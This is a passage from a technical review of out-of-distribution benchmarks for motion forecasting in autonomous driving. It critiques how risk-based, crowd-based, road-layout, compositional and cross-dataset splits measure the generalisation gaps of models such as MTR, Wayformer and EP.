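The counterfactual paths made only a modest difference. With scenes ranked by their recorded paths alone, MTR's collision rate was 115% higher on the test set than on the validation set, compared with 127% higher for the full method.

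When the score used only recorded paths, MTR's minFDE was about 4% higher on the test scenes. When it used only extrapolated paths, minFDE was about 4% lower. These differences are small, but they have a plausible explanation. The recorded paths include the future that the model has to predict. Suppose ten cars approach a crossing in the same way and one of them brakes sharply. A score based on recorded paths puts that car in the test set and leaves the other nine in training, so the model learns, correctly for its training data, that cars in this situation never brake sharply. The split therefore changes p(y | x) as well as p(x). A split based only on extrapolated paths leaves p(y | x) unchanged, because the score depends only on the past.

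Stoler and colleagues also tried to reduce the collisions by changing the training. They multiplied each road user's loss by its risk score, gave the network the score of the extrapolated paths as an extra input, and trained it to give more weight to whichever path collided least. On the risky test scenes, the collision rate fell by 14% for MTR, to 0.086, and by 6% for A-VRNN. An existing remedy, describing positions relative to the lane, lowered the rate by 1% for MTR and raised it by 4% for A-VRNN.

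The changes made MTR less accurate on the test scenes, raising its minFDE by 20%, to 1.91 m, while A-VRNN's fell by 11%. MTR's collision rate fell on both the validation scenes, from 0.044 to 0.037, and the test scenes, but the relative gap between these ordinary and risky scenes did not narrow. The rate on the test scenes was 127% higher than on the validation scenes before the changes and 132% higher after them.

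### Three splits of the same 45,000 scenes

Navarro and colleagues applied their method in three ways to about 45,000 WOMD scenes. Each time, they used 70% of the scenes for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. They also made a uniform random split for comparison.

BackgroundAgents ranks scenes by their number of bystanders, from none to about 500, using labels that Roelofs and colleagues collected for their deletion tests. Navarro and colleagues held out the scenes with the most bystanders, then deleted every bystander from them, so the models train on scenes with bystanders and are tested on scenes without any. An appendix to the paper instead describes the test as exposing the models to dense crowds. The lower collision rates on this test fit the deletions better, because fewer road users remain to collide with.

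**EgoSafeShift** ranks scenes by a version of the SafeShift score calculated from the automated car's point of view, so a near miss between two distant cars matters less than a cyclist turning across the automated car's path.

**Environments** holds out unusual road layouts. Navarro and colleagues converted each map into a graph, a set of points with links between them, and summarised the graph with an existing method called NetLSD. To see how this works, imagine heating one point of the graph and letting the heat spread along the links. In a dense grid of streets, the heat escapes in many directions, but on an isolated road it can only move forwards or back. NetLSD records how much heat remains at the starting point after a time t, added up over all starting points:

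$$h(t)=\sum_j e^{-\lambda_j t},$$

where the λⱼ are the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. Short times reflect local connections, and long times reflect the overall layout.

The researchers then sorted the scenes into ten clusters with similar values of h, and held out the clusters with the highest silhouette scores. For one scene, this score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where a is the average distance to the other scenes in its cluster and b the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. It is high for a compact cluster far from everything else. Since the method selects whole clusters, mostly of long, straight corridors, the test set is not the end of a single ranking, as it is in the other two benchmarks.

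Two unrelated test sets that each contain 15% of the scenes would share about 8% of their combined scenes. The actual overlaps were 8% or 9%, except for the 1% between BackgroundAgents and EgoSafeShift. Scenes with many bystanders must therefore seldom get high risk scores. A likely cause is that the toolkit from Navarro and colleagues divides a scene's total risk by its number of road users, so one dangerous encounter adds little to the score of a scene with hundreds of bystanders. If so, the safety benchmark mostly leaves out scenes that are both crowded and dangerous.

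### How much the errors rose

Navarro and colleagues trained four forecasters: AutoBot (1.5 million parameters), SceneTransformer (7.6 million), Wayformer (15.1 million) and a version of MTR that they cut from 60 million to 27.2 million parameters to save computing power. They also trained a naive model with 624,000 parameters, the small network that receives only the target's past movement. The table shows how much BrierFDE, their name for brier-minFDE, changed from the validation scenes to the test scenes.

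| Model | Uniform | BackgroundAgents | EgoSafeShift | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | +1.2% | +11.4% | +2.9% | −4.2% |
| AutoBot | −0.6% | +21.7% | +17.0% | +28.7% |
| SceneTransformer | +0.9% | +23.4% | +7.8% | +16.7% |
| Wayformer | +0.5% | +20.2% | +9.8% | +7.9% |
| MTR | 0.0% | +21.2% | +8.8% | +7.3% |
| Mean of all five | +0.4% | +19.6% | +9.3% | +11.3% |
| Mean without the naive model | +0.2% | +21.6% | +10.9% | +15.1% |

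The mean reported by Navarro and colleagues includes the naive model, so it understates the rise for forecasters that a developer might use. The rise on Environments also varied widely between models, from 7% for MTR to 29% for AutoBot.

Collision rates rose most on EgoSafeShift, by an average of 25.6%, although the error rose least there. This agrees with the SafeShift result but has the same uncertainty. Navarro and colleagues don't report how often the recorded paths collide, so some of the rise may come from tighter scenes. The average collision rate fell by 21.9% on BackgroundAgents and by 5.4% on Environments.

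AutoBot's figures need some caution. On the validation scenes of EgoSafeShift, its minFDE (2.76 m) was lower than its minADE (2.91 m). This is odd because forecast errors normally grow with time, as they do for the other models, so the final error is usually larger than the average.

### One score for accuracy and one for stability

A poor model can have a small OOD gap simply because its forecasts were already bad on familiar scenes. Navarro and colleagues therefore give each model two scores. Both start from the ratio between a reference error and the model's own error m, calculated separately for the validation and test scenes:

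$$\rho=\frac{m^{\text{reference}}}{m^{\text{model}}}.$$

The score on one benchmark is the average, over a set M of five error measures, of

$$r_b=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\sqrt{\rho_{\text{seen}}\;\rho_{\text{unseen}}}.$$

The reference for the quality score is the naive model on the same scenes, and the reference for stability is the same forecaster trained and tested on the uniform split. A score above 1 means the model did better than the reference.

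On EgoSafeShift, for example, the naive model's BrierFDE was 11.48 on the validation scenes and 11.81 on the test scenes, while Wayformer's was 2.59 and 2.85. The ratios are 4.43 and 4.15, and the square root of their product is 4.29. Averaging this with the other four measures gives a quality score of 3.26. Collision rate lowers the average because Wayformer's paths run into other road users more often than the naive model's.

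Averaging each model's scores over the three benchmarks gives:

| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The quality and stability rankings are nearly reversed. The naive model ranks last for quality but first for stability, and the two best models for quality are the two worst for stability. Navarro and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores measure different aspects of robustness.

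However, the stability score is flawed because its two ratios compare errors on different scenes. Wayformer's stability on EgoSafeShift is 1.03, which suggests it did slightly better than without a shift, but its error rose by 9.8% from validation to test. Removing the risky scenes had made the validation set easier, so Wayformer's error there was lower than on the uniform validation set. In the score, this more than offset its higher error on the risky scenes.

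The naive model's first place is also doubtful because it depends on one benchmark, Environments, where the model's stability is 1.19, compared with 0.95 on each of the other two. Without Environments, the model would come fourth out of five.

The naive model's errors on the Environments split are suspiciously low. Every split contains the same 45,000 scenes, so the average error over all of them should be similar however the researchers divide them. Weighting the validation and test errors by 85% and 15% gives the naive model an average BrierFDE of about 11.2 on the uniform split, but only 8.4 on Environments. The scenes are no easier, so the training run probably turned out better. For Wayformer, the same calculation gives an average about 16% higher on Environments than on the uniform split.

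Navarro and colleagues attribute all the differences between results to the shift, but they trained each model only once per benchmark, which isn't enough to support that conclusion. Repeated runs would show how much the errors vary by chance. They would also show whether the order of the stability ranking is meaningful, which is uncertain because three of the five scores are within 0.05 of each other.

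### Harder or less familiar?

The errors on the held-out scenes could be higher because the scenes are unfamiliar or because they are harder for any forecaster.

The naive model offers a rough way to tell these apart, although Navarro and colleagues use it only as a reference for the quality score. Its inputs exclude the map and other road users, so an unfamiliar road layout or a missing crowd can't directly affect its predictions. If its error rises, the movements must be harder to predict from the past, or unlike those in training.

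On BackgroundAgents, the naive model's error rose by 11.4%, about half the average rise of 21.6% for the other four. Deleting the bystanders can't have affected the naive model, because it never receives them as input. So a good part of the other models' rise probably comes from how people drive in crowded places, where they often have to stop and start, rather than from the models' reliance on bystanders. Testing the models on the same scenes with the bystanders left in would show the effect of the deletions directly.

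On Environments, the naive model's error fell by 4.2% while the four forecasters that use the map got worse, so unfamiliar road layouts better explain their decline than harder scenes do. BackgroundAgents causes the largest drop in performance by raw average, but Environments causes the largest drop relative to the naive model's change.

EgoSafeShift's results are harder to interpret this way. The naive model's error rose by only 2.9%, and the others' by an average of 10.9%. But risky scenes are often hard to predict because of how people respond to each other, and the naive model has no information about that. It can't predict that a driver will brake for a pedestrian, whether or not the scene is in the training set. The rise in its error may therefore understate how much harder these scenes are.

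Another weakness of this control is that its result depends on the units and the measure. On BackgroundAgents, the naive model's error rose by a smaller percentage than the others' but by more metres, 1.4 compared with 0.6 to 1.1, because its error was much larger to begin with. On Environments, the naive model's miss rate *rose* by 6.7%, not far below the other four models' 7.7% to 10.7%, so on that measure most of the gap could be due to difficulty.

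The naive model was also trained on the seen scenes, so unfamiliar movements can raise its error too. A Kalman filter doesn't have this problem, because it learns nothing from the training set. Kalman difficulty, the measure Feng and colleagues use, would show whether the held-out movements are further from steady motion, and the ScenarioCharacterization toolkit already calculates it.

Held-out cases can also turn out to resemble the training data. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) tests models that predict the properties of materials. One test held out all structures with five or more chemical elements, which is one end of a ranking by complexity. The error on them was lower than on the ordinary test set. In the model's internal representation, these structures lay well within the range of the training data, so the model only had to interpolate.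 Another test held out every material that contains hydrogen, and the error grew fivefold as the training set grew from 10,000 to a million examples. In both tests, the property that defined the held-out group didn't show how far the group was from what the model had learned.

### Two models on the same scenes

A cleaner control keeps the test scenes fixed and changes the training data. Researchers train a second model on the same number of examples, including some like the held-out cases, and test both models on the same scenes. Any difference between the models' results must then come from their training, not from the difficulty of the scenes.

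In the invented example, the first model's error was 2.0 m on the roundabout and 3.2 m on the left turn and hard braking. Suppose a second model, trained on a mix that includes other left turns and other cases of hard braking, has an error of 2.9 m on the same two scenes. The rise of 1.2 m then splits into

$$\underbrace{(3.2-2.9)}_{\text{unfamiliar}}+\underbrace{(2.9-2.0)}_{\text{harder}}=0.3+0.9.$$

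Three quarters of the apparent failure to generalise would be due to harder scenes, and recording more left turns would help only a little.

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under distribution shift, uses this control where it can. One dataset tests whether models trained to find wheat heads in photographs of European fields can also find them in North American ones. Wheat may grow more densely in some places, which makes the heads harder for any model to separate. But training on photographs from both regions raised accuracy on the North American ones from 49.6% to 63.3%, so much of the original failure came from unfamiliarity. In a similar test on satellite photographs, mixed training raised accuracy in the worst region from 32.3% to 48.6%. These examples don't show how common such failures are, because *WILDS* includes only datasets with a large drop in performance.

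The mixed training set needs enough of the new cases to affect what the model learns. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) describes an early version of the test, using newly collected images for the CIFAR-10 image benchmark. The researchers added 1,010 of the new images to the training set and tested on the other 1,011. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another. They concluded that the new images did not come from a very different distribution. They may be right, but 1,010 images might also have been too few to teach the model much, since the original training set has 50,000.

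The cyclone experiment had this cleaner design because it compared forecasts of the same storms from models trained with and without strong cyclones. It is therefore stronger evidence of a failure to generalise than the driving benchmarks, although the benchmarks cover more models.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose a method that doesn't need a second forecaster. They train a classifier to tell whether an input comes from the training distribution P or the test distribution Q. Inputs that it can't place confidently are common to both, and the method gives these more weight to form a shared distribution S. If R_P(x) and R_Q(x) are the model's expected errors on input x with the outcomes that follow it in training and in the test, the rise in error is

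$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{more hard but familiar cases}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed outcomes}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{rare or unseen cases}}.$$

They apply it to a model that predicts whether people have a job. The model was trained on data from West Virginia, where its accuracy is 70%, compared with 61% in Maryland. If the first term were large, reweighting the West Virginian data to resemble Maryland could help. If the last term were large, researchers would need data on groups of people who are rare in West Virginia.

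This method works poorly with a sharp cutoff. If every scene with more than 100 bystanders is in the test set and every other scene is in training, a classifier that receives the number of bystanders can separate the two sets perfectly, which leaves no shared cases. Researchers could describe the scenes by other properties, such as speed and road type, but the result would then depend on which properties they chose. The last term also includes new cases that are hard for any model, so it doesn't separate difficulty from unfamiliarity in the cases where that matters most.

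For the driving benchmarks, the cleaner control would need little or no extra training. Navarro and colleagues have already trained models on the uniform split, which includes crowded, risky and corridor scenes, and those training sets are the same size as the ones for the held-out splits. About 1,000 scenes in each held-out set are also in the uniform test set, so neither version of a forecaster trained on them. Testing both versions on those scenes would show how much of the forecaster's error comes from unfamiliarity, provided that the researchers delete the bystanders for both versions in BackgroundAgents. For SafeShift, the overlap should be about 7,000 scenes, and cmubig has published the splits and the settings for training MTR on each. Neither paper reports this comparison.

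## Holding out new combinations of familiar situations

Very different scenes can have the same risk score. A car tailgating another on a motorway and a car passing a child at the kerb might both score 8. If a forecaster does badly on all scenes that score 8 or more, a developer can't tell whether speed, short gaps or pedestrians are causing the errors. Cluster labels have the same drawback when each cluster mixes many features.

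Splits on one property can also miss failures on combinations. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and the training data contain only the first three of these situations:

| Situation | Distance over the next 3 s (m) |
|---|---|
| Straight on, nobody near | 30 |
| Straight on, cyclist on the right | 26 |
| Right turn, nobody near | 18 |
| Right turn, cyclist on the right | ? |

A network that adds the two effects takes off 4 m for the cyclist and 12 m for the turn, and predicts 14 m. A network that applies only the larger effect predicts 18 m. Both networks fit the training data perfectly, but both predictions may be wrong, because a driver who lets the cyclist pass before turning might stop after 5 m.

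### Wrinkled envelopes

The test for this kind of failure comes from image labelling. In compositional zero-shot learning, a model has to recognise an object with a certain attribute, such as a wrinkled envelope, without having trained on any images of that pair. Purushwalkam, Nickel and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Task-Driven Modular Networks for Zero-Shot Compositional Learning* that it could learn to do this from images of white envelopes, white paper and wrinkled paper. This is difficult because the same attribute looks different on different objects. For example, wrinkles on an envelope look very different from wrinkles on a dog.

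One of their datasets has 245 objects and 115 attributes, which make 28,175 possible pairs. The training images cover 1,262 of these, and the test images cover 400 familiar pairs and 400 new ones. Earlier tests had used only new pairs. When the researchers tested on both kinds, simple baselines did about as well as, or better than, the leading methods.

### From one second of traffic to a grid

Stoler, Francis and Oh applied this idea to motion forecasting in *LongComp*, for the first time as far as they know. Each road user has an ego context (its own movement and the road around it) and a social context (the other road users nearby), which take the place of the object and attribute. The researchers use these contexts to decide which road users to keep out of training. The forecaster predicts paths as usual and doesn't have to name the contexts.

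They start with features from the observed past, which in WOMD lasts about a second. The ego features include speed, acceleration, the curve of the path, compliance with the speed limit, and distances to stop signs, crossings and traffic lights. The social features include how crowded the scene is. For the nearest road user in each relative position (ahead, behind, crossing from the left and so on), they also include how fast the gap is closing and how far apart in time the two would reach the point where their paths come closest. If a type of road user or sign is absent, its features are zero and a separate number marks it as missing.

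This gives 346 numbers for the ego context and 1,443 for the social one. An autoencoder, a network with two halves, then compresses each list to 16 numbers. The first half computes the short list, and the second estimates the original list from it. Training penalises errors in that estimate, so the short list has to keep most of the information. A second loss term encourages the short lists to form compact groups. Cars, pedestrians and cyclists have separate autoencoders because they move differently.

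Finally, k-means sorts the short lists into 11 clusters for each kind of context. Every road user therefore has one of 11 ego contexts and one of 11 social contexts, which makes a grid of 121 possible pairs for each type of road user.

Because the labels use only the past, the split leaves p(y | x) unchanged, unlike a split by SafeShift's score for recorded paths.

### Which cells to withhold

The grid below is an invented example with four ego contexts and four social contexts. In it, turning is the hardest ego context to forecast and a crossing cyclist is the hardest social context. "Open" marks pairs withheld only in the open-world setting, and "both" marks pairs withheld in both settings.

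| | Nobody near | Following a car | Car closing from behind | Cyclist crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steady in lane** | train | train | train | open |
| **Waiting at a light** | train | train | train | open |
| **Slowing for a stop sign** | train | train | train | both |
| **Turning** | open | open | both | both |

In the open-world setting, the researchers withhold the whole row and column, so the model never trains on turning cars or crossing cyclists. Every test case then has at least one part that never occurs in training. In the closed-world setting, they return half of each to the training data. The model trains on turning cars with nobody near and on cyclists crossing in front of a car steady in its lane, but never on a turning car with a crossing cyclist.

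In these terms, training FourCastNet without any strong cyclones was an open-world test, and training it without those from a single ocean basin was a closed-world test.

The names can mislead readers who know the image-labelling literature. *Open World Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (Mancini, Naeem and colleagues, 2021) uses "open world" for a test in which the model chooses among all 28,175 attribute-object pairs, including absurd ones such as a ripe dog, instead of a list of 1,662. Every object and attribute still appears in training.

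Stoler, Francis and Oh choose which contexts to withhold by calculating each road user's Kalman difficulty 2, 4 and 6 seconds ahead and averaging it over each context. They withhold the ego context and the social context with the highest averages, then those with the next highest, until the test set is large enough. In both settings, the average difficulty is about 20% higher for the test cases than for the validation cases.

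### Balancing the score for difficulty

A test set with a larger share of difficult cases will have a higher average error even if the model has lost no skill. Suppose a model's error is 3 m on easy cases, 6 m on medium ones and 9 m on hard ones, whether or not it has trained on similar cases. If the validation set is 90% easy, 7% medium and 3% hard, the average error is 3.39 m. If the test set is 80% easy, 12% medium and 8% hard, the average is 3.84 m, so the error appears to be 13% higher on the test set.

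The researchers therefore average the error within each difficulty class, then average the classes with equal weight. In the example, this gives 6 m for both sets and a gap of zero. They take the classes from Feng and colleagues, who count a Kalman error below 30 m as easy, 30 to 50 m as medium and 50 to 100 m as hard. The correction is only partial, because the classes are wide and the test cases could still be harder within each one. Equal weighting also makes a third of the score depend on the few hard cases, so chance affects the result more.

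### How large the gaps were

The forecaster was a version of MTR reduced to about 2.5 million parameters. In the closed-world setting, its minADE was 0.2% higher on the withheld pairs than on the validation pairs, its minFDE 7.8% higher and its brier-minFDE 6.9% higher, an average of 5.0%. In the open-world setting, the increases were 7.8%, 19.0% and 17.4%, an average of 14.7%. Both averages give the final error nearly double weight, because brier-minFDE is minFDE plus a penalty, which was about 0.5 in every case.

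Much of the difference between the open-world and closed-world gaps comes from a lower validation error in the open-world setting, perhaps because the hardest contexts are missing from that validation set altogether. MTR's validation minFDE was 4.63 m in the closed-world setting and 4.33 m in the open-world one, while its test errors were closer, at 4.99 m and 5.15 m. If we compare the open-world test errors with the closed-world validation errors, the average gap falls from 14.7% to about 7%. Stoler, Francis and Oh instead attribute the larger open-world gap to the missing parts, because the difficulty of the two test sets rose by a similar amount.

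A direct comparison would test both models on the cells marked "both". Neither model has trained on those pairs, but only the closed-world model has trained on all of their parts. The difference in their results would show how much training on all the parts helps, as long as the training sets were of similar size. *LongComp* doesn't report this test.

### Two remedies

The first remedy adapts the method that Purushwalkam and colleagues had built for images. Their network contains layers of small modules, and a separate gating network decides how much each module contributes to the next layer. The input to module j in layer i is

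$$x_j^{(i)}=\sum_k g_{k\to j}^{(i)}\,o_k^{(i-1)},$$

where o is the output of a module in the layer before and the weights g are positive and add up to 1. For images, the gating network receives the names of the object and the attribute. A new pair gets a new set of weights, but the modules stay the same, so in principle the network can reuse what it learned from other pairs.

In the driving version, three layers of 12 modules sit in the middle of MTR and modify its internal representation of the road user. The gating network receives the 16 ego numbers and the 16 social numbers instead of the cluster labels, so it can also compute weights for contexts that were not in training. The researchers retrained the autoencoders on the training cases alone to keep test cases from influencing the ego and social numbers.

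The second remedy is an auxiliary head, a small extra output that predicts how large the Kalman filter's error will be after 2, 4 and 6 seconds. Training this head pushes the network to represent whether a road user is about to depart from its current motion. Makansi and colleagues had used the same signal in their contrastive loss. Calculating the filter's actual error requires the road user's future path, but the head needs that error only during training. Together, the two remedies add fewer than 100,000 parameters.

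The table gives minFDE on the validation and test pairs. The last two columns give the change from plain MTR's validation error, averaged over the three measures.

| Setting | Model | minFDE (m) | Change, validation | Change, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed world | MTR | 4.63 / 4.99 | – | +5.0% |
| Closed world | With gating modules | 4.63 / 4.94 | −0.2% | +4.0% |
| Closed world | With difficulty head | 4.37 / 4.85 | −4.5% | +2.4% |
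| Closed world | With both | 4.41 / 4.84 | −4.0% | +2.8% |
| Open world | MTR | 4.33 / 5.15 | – | +14.7% |
| Open world | With gating modules | 4.41 / 5.13 | +1.7% | +14.3% |
| Open world | With difficulty head | 4.52 / 5.17 | +4.6% | +15.3% |
| Open world | With both | 4.28 / 5.01 | −1.2% | +11.5% |

Stoler, Francis and Oh conclude that the two remedies together cut the gap from 5.0% to 2.8% in the closed world and from 14.7% to 11.5% in the open world, and improved accuracy on familiar pairs by 4.0% and 1.2%. However, the reduced gaps compare the improved model's test error with the *old* model's validation error. An OOD gap normally uses the same model's validation error, which puts the improved model's gap at about 7.2% in the closed world, larger than before, and 12.8% in the open world. Test error did fall, by an average of about 2% in the closed world and 3% in the open world. But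 in the closed world the remedies helped more on familiar pairs than on new ones, so they seem to have made MTR a better forecaster in general without making it better at combining contexts.

The results for the separate remedies are hard to explain. In the closed world, the difficulty head alone did slightly better than both remedies together. In the open world, the difficulty head alone made MTR worse, and so did the gating modules alone on familiar pairs, yet the two together gave the best result. The remedies may depend on each other when a context is new. The pattern could also be due to chance, since the paper reports no repeated runs and most of the differences are only a few per cent.

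There is also reason to expect little from the gating modules alone. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) reports that networks can fail on new combinations even when they receive each factor separately, because later layers mix the factors again and memorise the training cases. Giving MTR separate ego and social numbers may therefore not be enough to make it combine them correctly.

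### Do the contexts mean anything to a driver?

The clusters' silhouette scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.50. By a common rule of thumb, a score above 0.25 indicates weak structure and one above 0.5 reasonable structure. At 0.31, a typical road user's average distance to others in its own cluster is about 70% of its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. Many road users near a boundary must therefore have close neighbours in a different context, and some of the "unseen" test cases may closely resemble training cases. The scores are also partly a result of the autoencoders' training, which encouraged compact clusters.

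The researchers show examples from several clusters with short descriptions of the shared behaviour, and these make sense. But they did not ask drivers to sort scenes to see whether drivers would group them similarly, and a cluster can be compact without matching anything a driver would recognise as one situation.

Even with a clear boundary, a new pair may not require new behaviour. A car waiting at a red light stays put whether or not another car stops behind it, so a forecaster could get that pair right without combining anything. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in a simpler task in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. They trained small networks to apply sequences of operations to strings of letters, such as sorting them or keeping only the vowels, and tested them on new sequences. Networks trained only on the final answers seemed to generalise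 when some new sequences were equivalent to familiar ones, but accuracy fell to nearly zero when the researchers removed these equivalences. They argue that a combination should count as unseen only if it requires a new mapping from input to output. Withholding difficult contexts probably makes trivial pairs less common in the driving test, but nobody has measured how many remain. The small closed-world gap could therefore mean that MTR combines contexts well or that few of the test pairs require it to combine them.

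The number of clusters could matter too, and Stoler, Francis and Oh report results only for k = 11. Using fewer, broader contexts would put many different situations in each withheld cell, while using more would make each cell narrower and might leave very similar neighbours in training. The choice of factors also matters. In *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel* (2026), models generalised to new combinations when the researchers described lighting by the direction of the shadow, but not when they described it by the position and direction of the lamp.

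The closed-world test is also fairly easy, because about half of each withheld context's 11 partners remain in training. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image classifiers on grids with different numbers of pairs. Performance on new pairs improved with more distinct pairs in training, but not with more images of the same pairs. They also proved that two pairs per value are enough if the network represents each pair as the sum of its parts, although networks learned such representations only from diverse data. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) reports that robots trained on few tasks often failed on new combinations even though every instruction had occurred in training. Real traffic combines far more than two factors, including weather, road layout and local habits, so training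 data cover a much smaller share of the possible combinations than in the closed-world grid. A forecaster could therefore do considerably worse in real traffic than the 5.0% gap suggests.

The experiments used about 500,000 paths from one dataset, WOMD, and one small version of one forecaster. One dataset is enough to show that the method works in practice, but not how large the gap is in general. Scenes in Argoverse 2 have a longer past, so the same features would describe more of each manoeuvre and could produce different clusters. Navarro and colleagues, who also use only WOMD, list this split among several that each fix a single way of dividing the data. Their framework could include it if c assigned each road user a pair of contexts and f withheld some of the pairs, but their three benchmarks don't test combinations.

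## Testing on data from another source or place

When training and test scenes come from the same dataset, as they do in public competitions with hidden test sets, they have the same sensors, map format and cities. A forecaster can therefore rely on peculiarities of the dataset without lowering its test score. For example, lane segments are longer in WOMD than in Argoverse 2 because the two teams made their maps differently. If a network learned to use segment length as a cue, testing it on scenes from the same dataset would not reveal this.

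### Making two datasets comparable

A forecaster built for Argoverse 2 expects five seconds of past movement, and WOMD provides 1.1. To test models on both datasets, Yao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations*, converted them to a common form:

| | Argoverse 2 | WOMD | Common form |
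|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 5 s | 1.1 s | 5 s |
| Future | 6 s | 8 s | 4.1 s |
| Lane boundaries | Yes | Not in junctions | Left out |
| Labels for junction lanes | Yes | No | Left out |
| Road users to predict | 1 | Up to 8 | 1 |
| Recording car among them | No | Yes | No |
| Target visible throughout | Yes | Not always | Yes |

WOMD scenes last 9.1 seconds, so a five-second past leaves 4.1 seconds to predict. From each WOMD scene, the researchers took the first listed target that was visible throughout and not the recording car. The list has no order, so this amounts to a random choice. They tested on the validation scenes of both datasets because they had no access to the competitions' hidden answers.

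The researchers retrained two existing forecasters on the reduced Argoverse 2 data to check whether leaving out map details made them less accurate. Accuracy on Argoverse 2 hardly changed.

In UniTraj, their framework for combining datasets, Feng and colleagues instead used two seconds of past motion to predict the next six. They predicted only vehicles and spaced the map points half a metre apart. They also dropped the vehicles' dimensions, which WOMD includes but nuScenes and Argoverse 2 don't.

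### Paths and roads as polynomials

The two existing forecasters were QCNet, with 7.6 million parameters, and Forecast-MAE, with 1.9 million. Both receive a vehicle's past as a list of positions, ten per second. Yao and colleagues compared them with their own model, EP (short for "Everything Polynomial"), which has about 345,000 parameters and receives smooth curves. EP describes the five-second past as

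$$s(\tau)=\sum_{n=0}^{5}\omega_n\binom{5}{n}\tau^n(1-\tau)^{5-n},$$

where τ runs from 0 at the start of the recording to 1 at the present, and each ωₙ is a control point on the ground. The curve starts at ω₀ and ends at ω₅, and the other four points pull it towards them. Six control points, or 12 numbers, replace 50 positions, or 100 numbers. Lanes and crossings get simpler curves with four control points. If a WOMD lane is too long for one curve, a program keeps halving it until each piece fits to within 10 cm.

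The output is also a curve. EP predicts the vehicle's position, velocity and acceleration after three and six seconds. Together with the current position, these make 14 numbers, exactly enough to determine a degree-six polynomial in two dimensions. The predicted path therefore starts where the vehicle is and can't zigzag from one time step to the next.

These restrictions are an inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others that designers build into a model before training. Suppose the tracking software behind one dataset misplaces cars by 20 cm in every tenth frame. A network that receives all 50 positions could learn to use this pattern, which would be useless or misleading on another dataset. A curve with six control points smooths out most of the error before the input reaches the network. The curve would also smooth out a real twitch of the steering wheel, but an earlier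 analysis by the same group found that curves of this degree describe real paths well. That analysis covered both WOMD and Argoverse 2, so the test data were not completely new to EP's designers.

### From Argoverse 2 to WOMD and back

The forecasters also differ in how they use the other road users in a scene, whose paths the Argoverse 2 competition doesn't score. Forecast-MAE predicts a single path for each of them, from the target's point of view, and gives errors in these paths less weight in training ("target first" in the table). QCNet predicts several paths for every road user, from that road user's point of view, and weights all the errors equally ("all alike"). The researchers trained EP in both ways, and trained all three models on the targets alone for comparison ("target only").

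In 2024, Yao and colleagues trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on WOMD. In their 2025 follow-up, they did the reverse. The figures are minFDE over six paths, in metres, first on scenes from the training source and then on scenes from the other source.

| Model | Trained on Argoverse 2 | Gap | Trained on WOMD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet, target only | 0.772 / 1.376 | 78% | – | – |
| QCNet, all alike | 0.701 / 1.016 | 45% | 0.696 / 1.212 | 74% |
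| Forecast-MAE, target only | 0.874 / 1.562 | 79% | – | – |
| Forecast-MAE, target first | 0.792 / 1.537 | 94% | 0.829 / 1.369 | 65% |
| EP, target only | 0.880 / 1.409 | 60% | – | – |
| EP, target first | 0.865 / 1.379 | 59% | 0.825 / 1.333 | 62% |
| EP, all alike | 0.922 / 1.150 | 25% | 0.802 / 1.196 | 49% |

After training on Argoverse 2, Forecast-MAE was more accurate than every version of EP on familiar scenes but less accurate than every version on WOMD. A developer who chose between them by competition score would have picked the model that transfers worse. QCNet had the lowest error on both datasets by this measure, but it lost more accuracy on WOMD than EP did. When the researchers scored only the path with the highest weight, the "all alike" version of EP was the most accurate on WOMD, with an average error of 1.14 m, against 1.32 m for QCNet and 1.74 m for Forecast-MAE.

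EP's small size doesn't fully explain its advantage. The researchers shrank QCNet to 413,000 parameters and Forecast-MAE to 313,000, and EP still transferred better. It even had lower errors on WOMD than the small QCNet when both predicted six paths.

Forecast-MAE also transferred poorly among nuPlan, nuScenes and WOMD in *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026). The paper attributes this to pre-training, in which the model fills in randomly hidden parts of scenes from a single dataset and may learn patterns specific to that dataset. Pre-training can't be the whole explanation, because Forecast-MAE still had the largest gap when Yao and colleagues left out the pre-training.

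Treating all road users alike helped both QCNet and EP when they trained on Argoverse 2. This is probably because the curators chose the targets for their interesting behaviour, while the other road users are closer to ordinary traffic. Training on everyone makes a model less dependent on one team's selection rule. The "target first" method hardly changed EP's gap and increased Forecast-MAE's. When the training and test datasets were swapped, treating all road users alike reduced EP's gap in average error over six paths from 84% to 70%, but increased QCNet's from 88% to 102%.

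The researchers also tried another common way to get more from the training data, adding mirror images of the Argoverse 2 scenes so that left turns became right turns. For the most heavily weighted path, EP's final error fell from 2.56 to 2.50 m on Argoverse 2 but rose from 3.45 to 3.53 m on WOMD. The mirrored scenes may not have helped on WOMD, which is also American, because they show traffic driving on the left.

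### Does the larger dataset transfer worse?

QCNet and the best version of EP both transferred worse when trained on WOMD than when trained on Argoverse 2. Yao and colleagues had expected the opposite, because WOMD's training set was more than twice as large, with 472,235 examples. QCNet's gap grew from 45% to 74%, and the gap of EP's best version doubled. The average error of the most heavily weighted path for this version of EP was 1.9% lower on WOMD than on Argoverse 2 when it was trained on Argoverse 2, but rose by 78% when it was trained on WOMD and tested on Argoverse 2.

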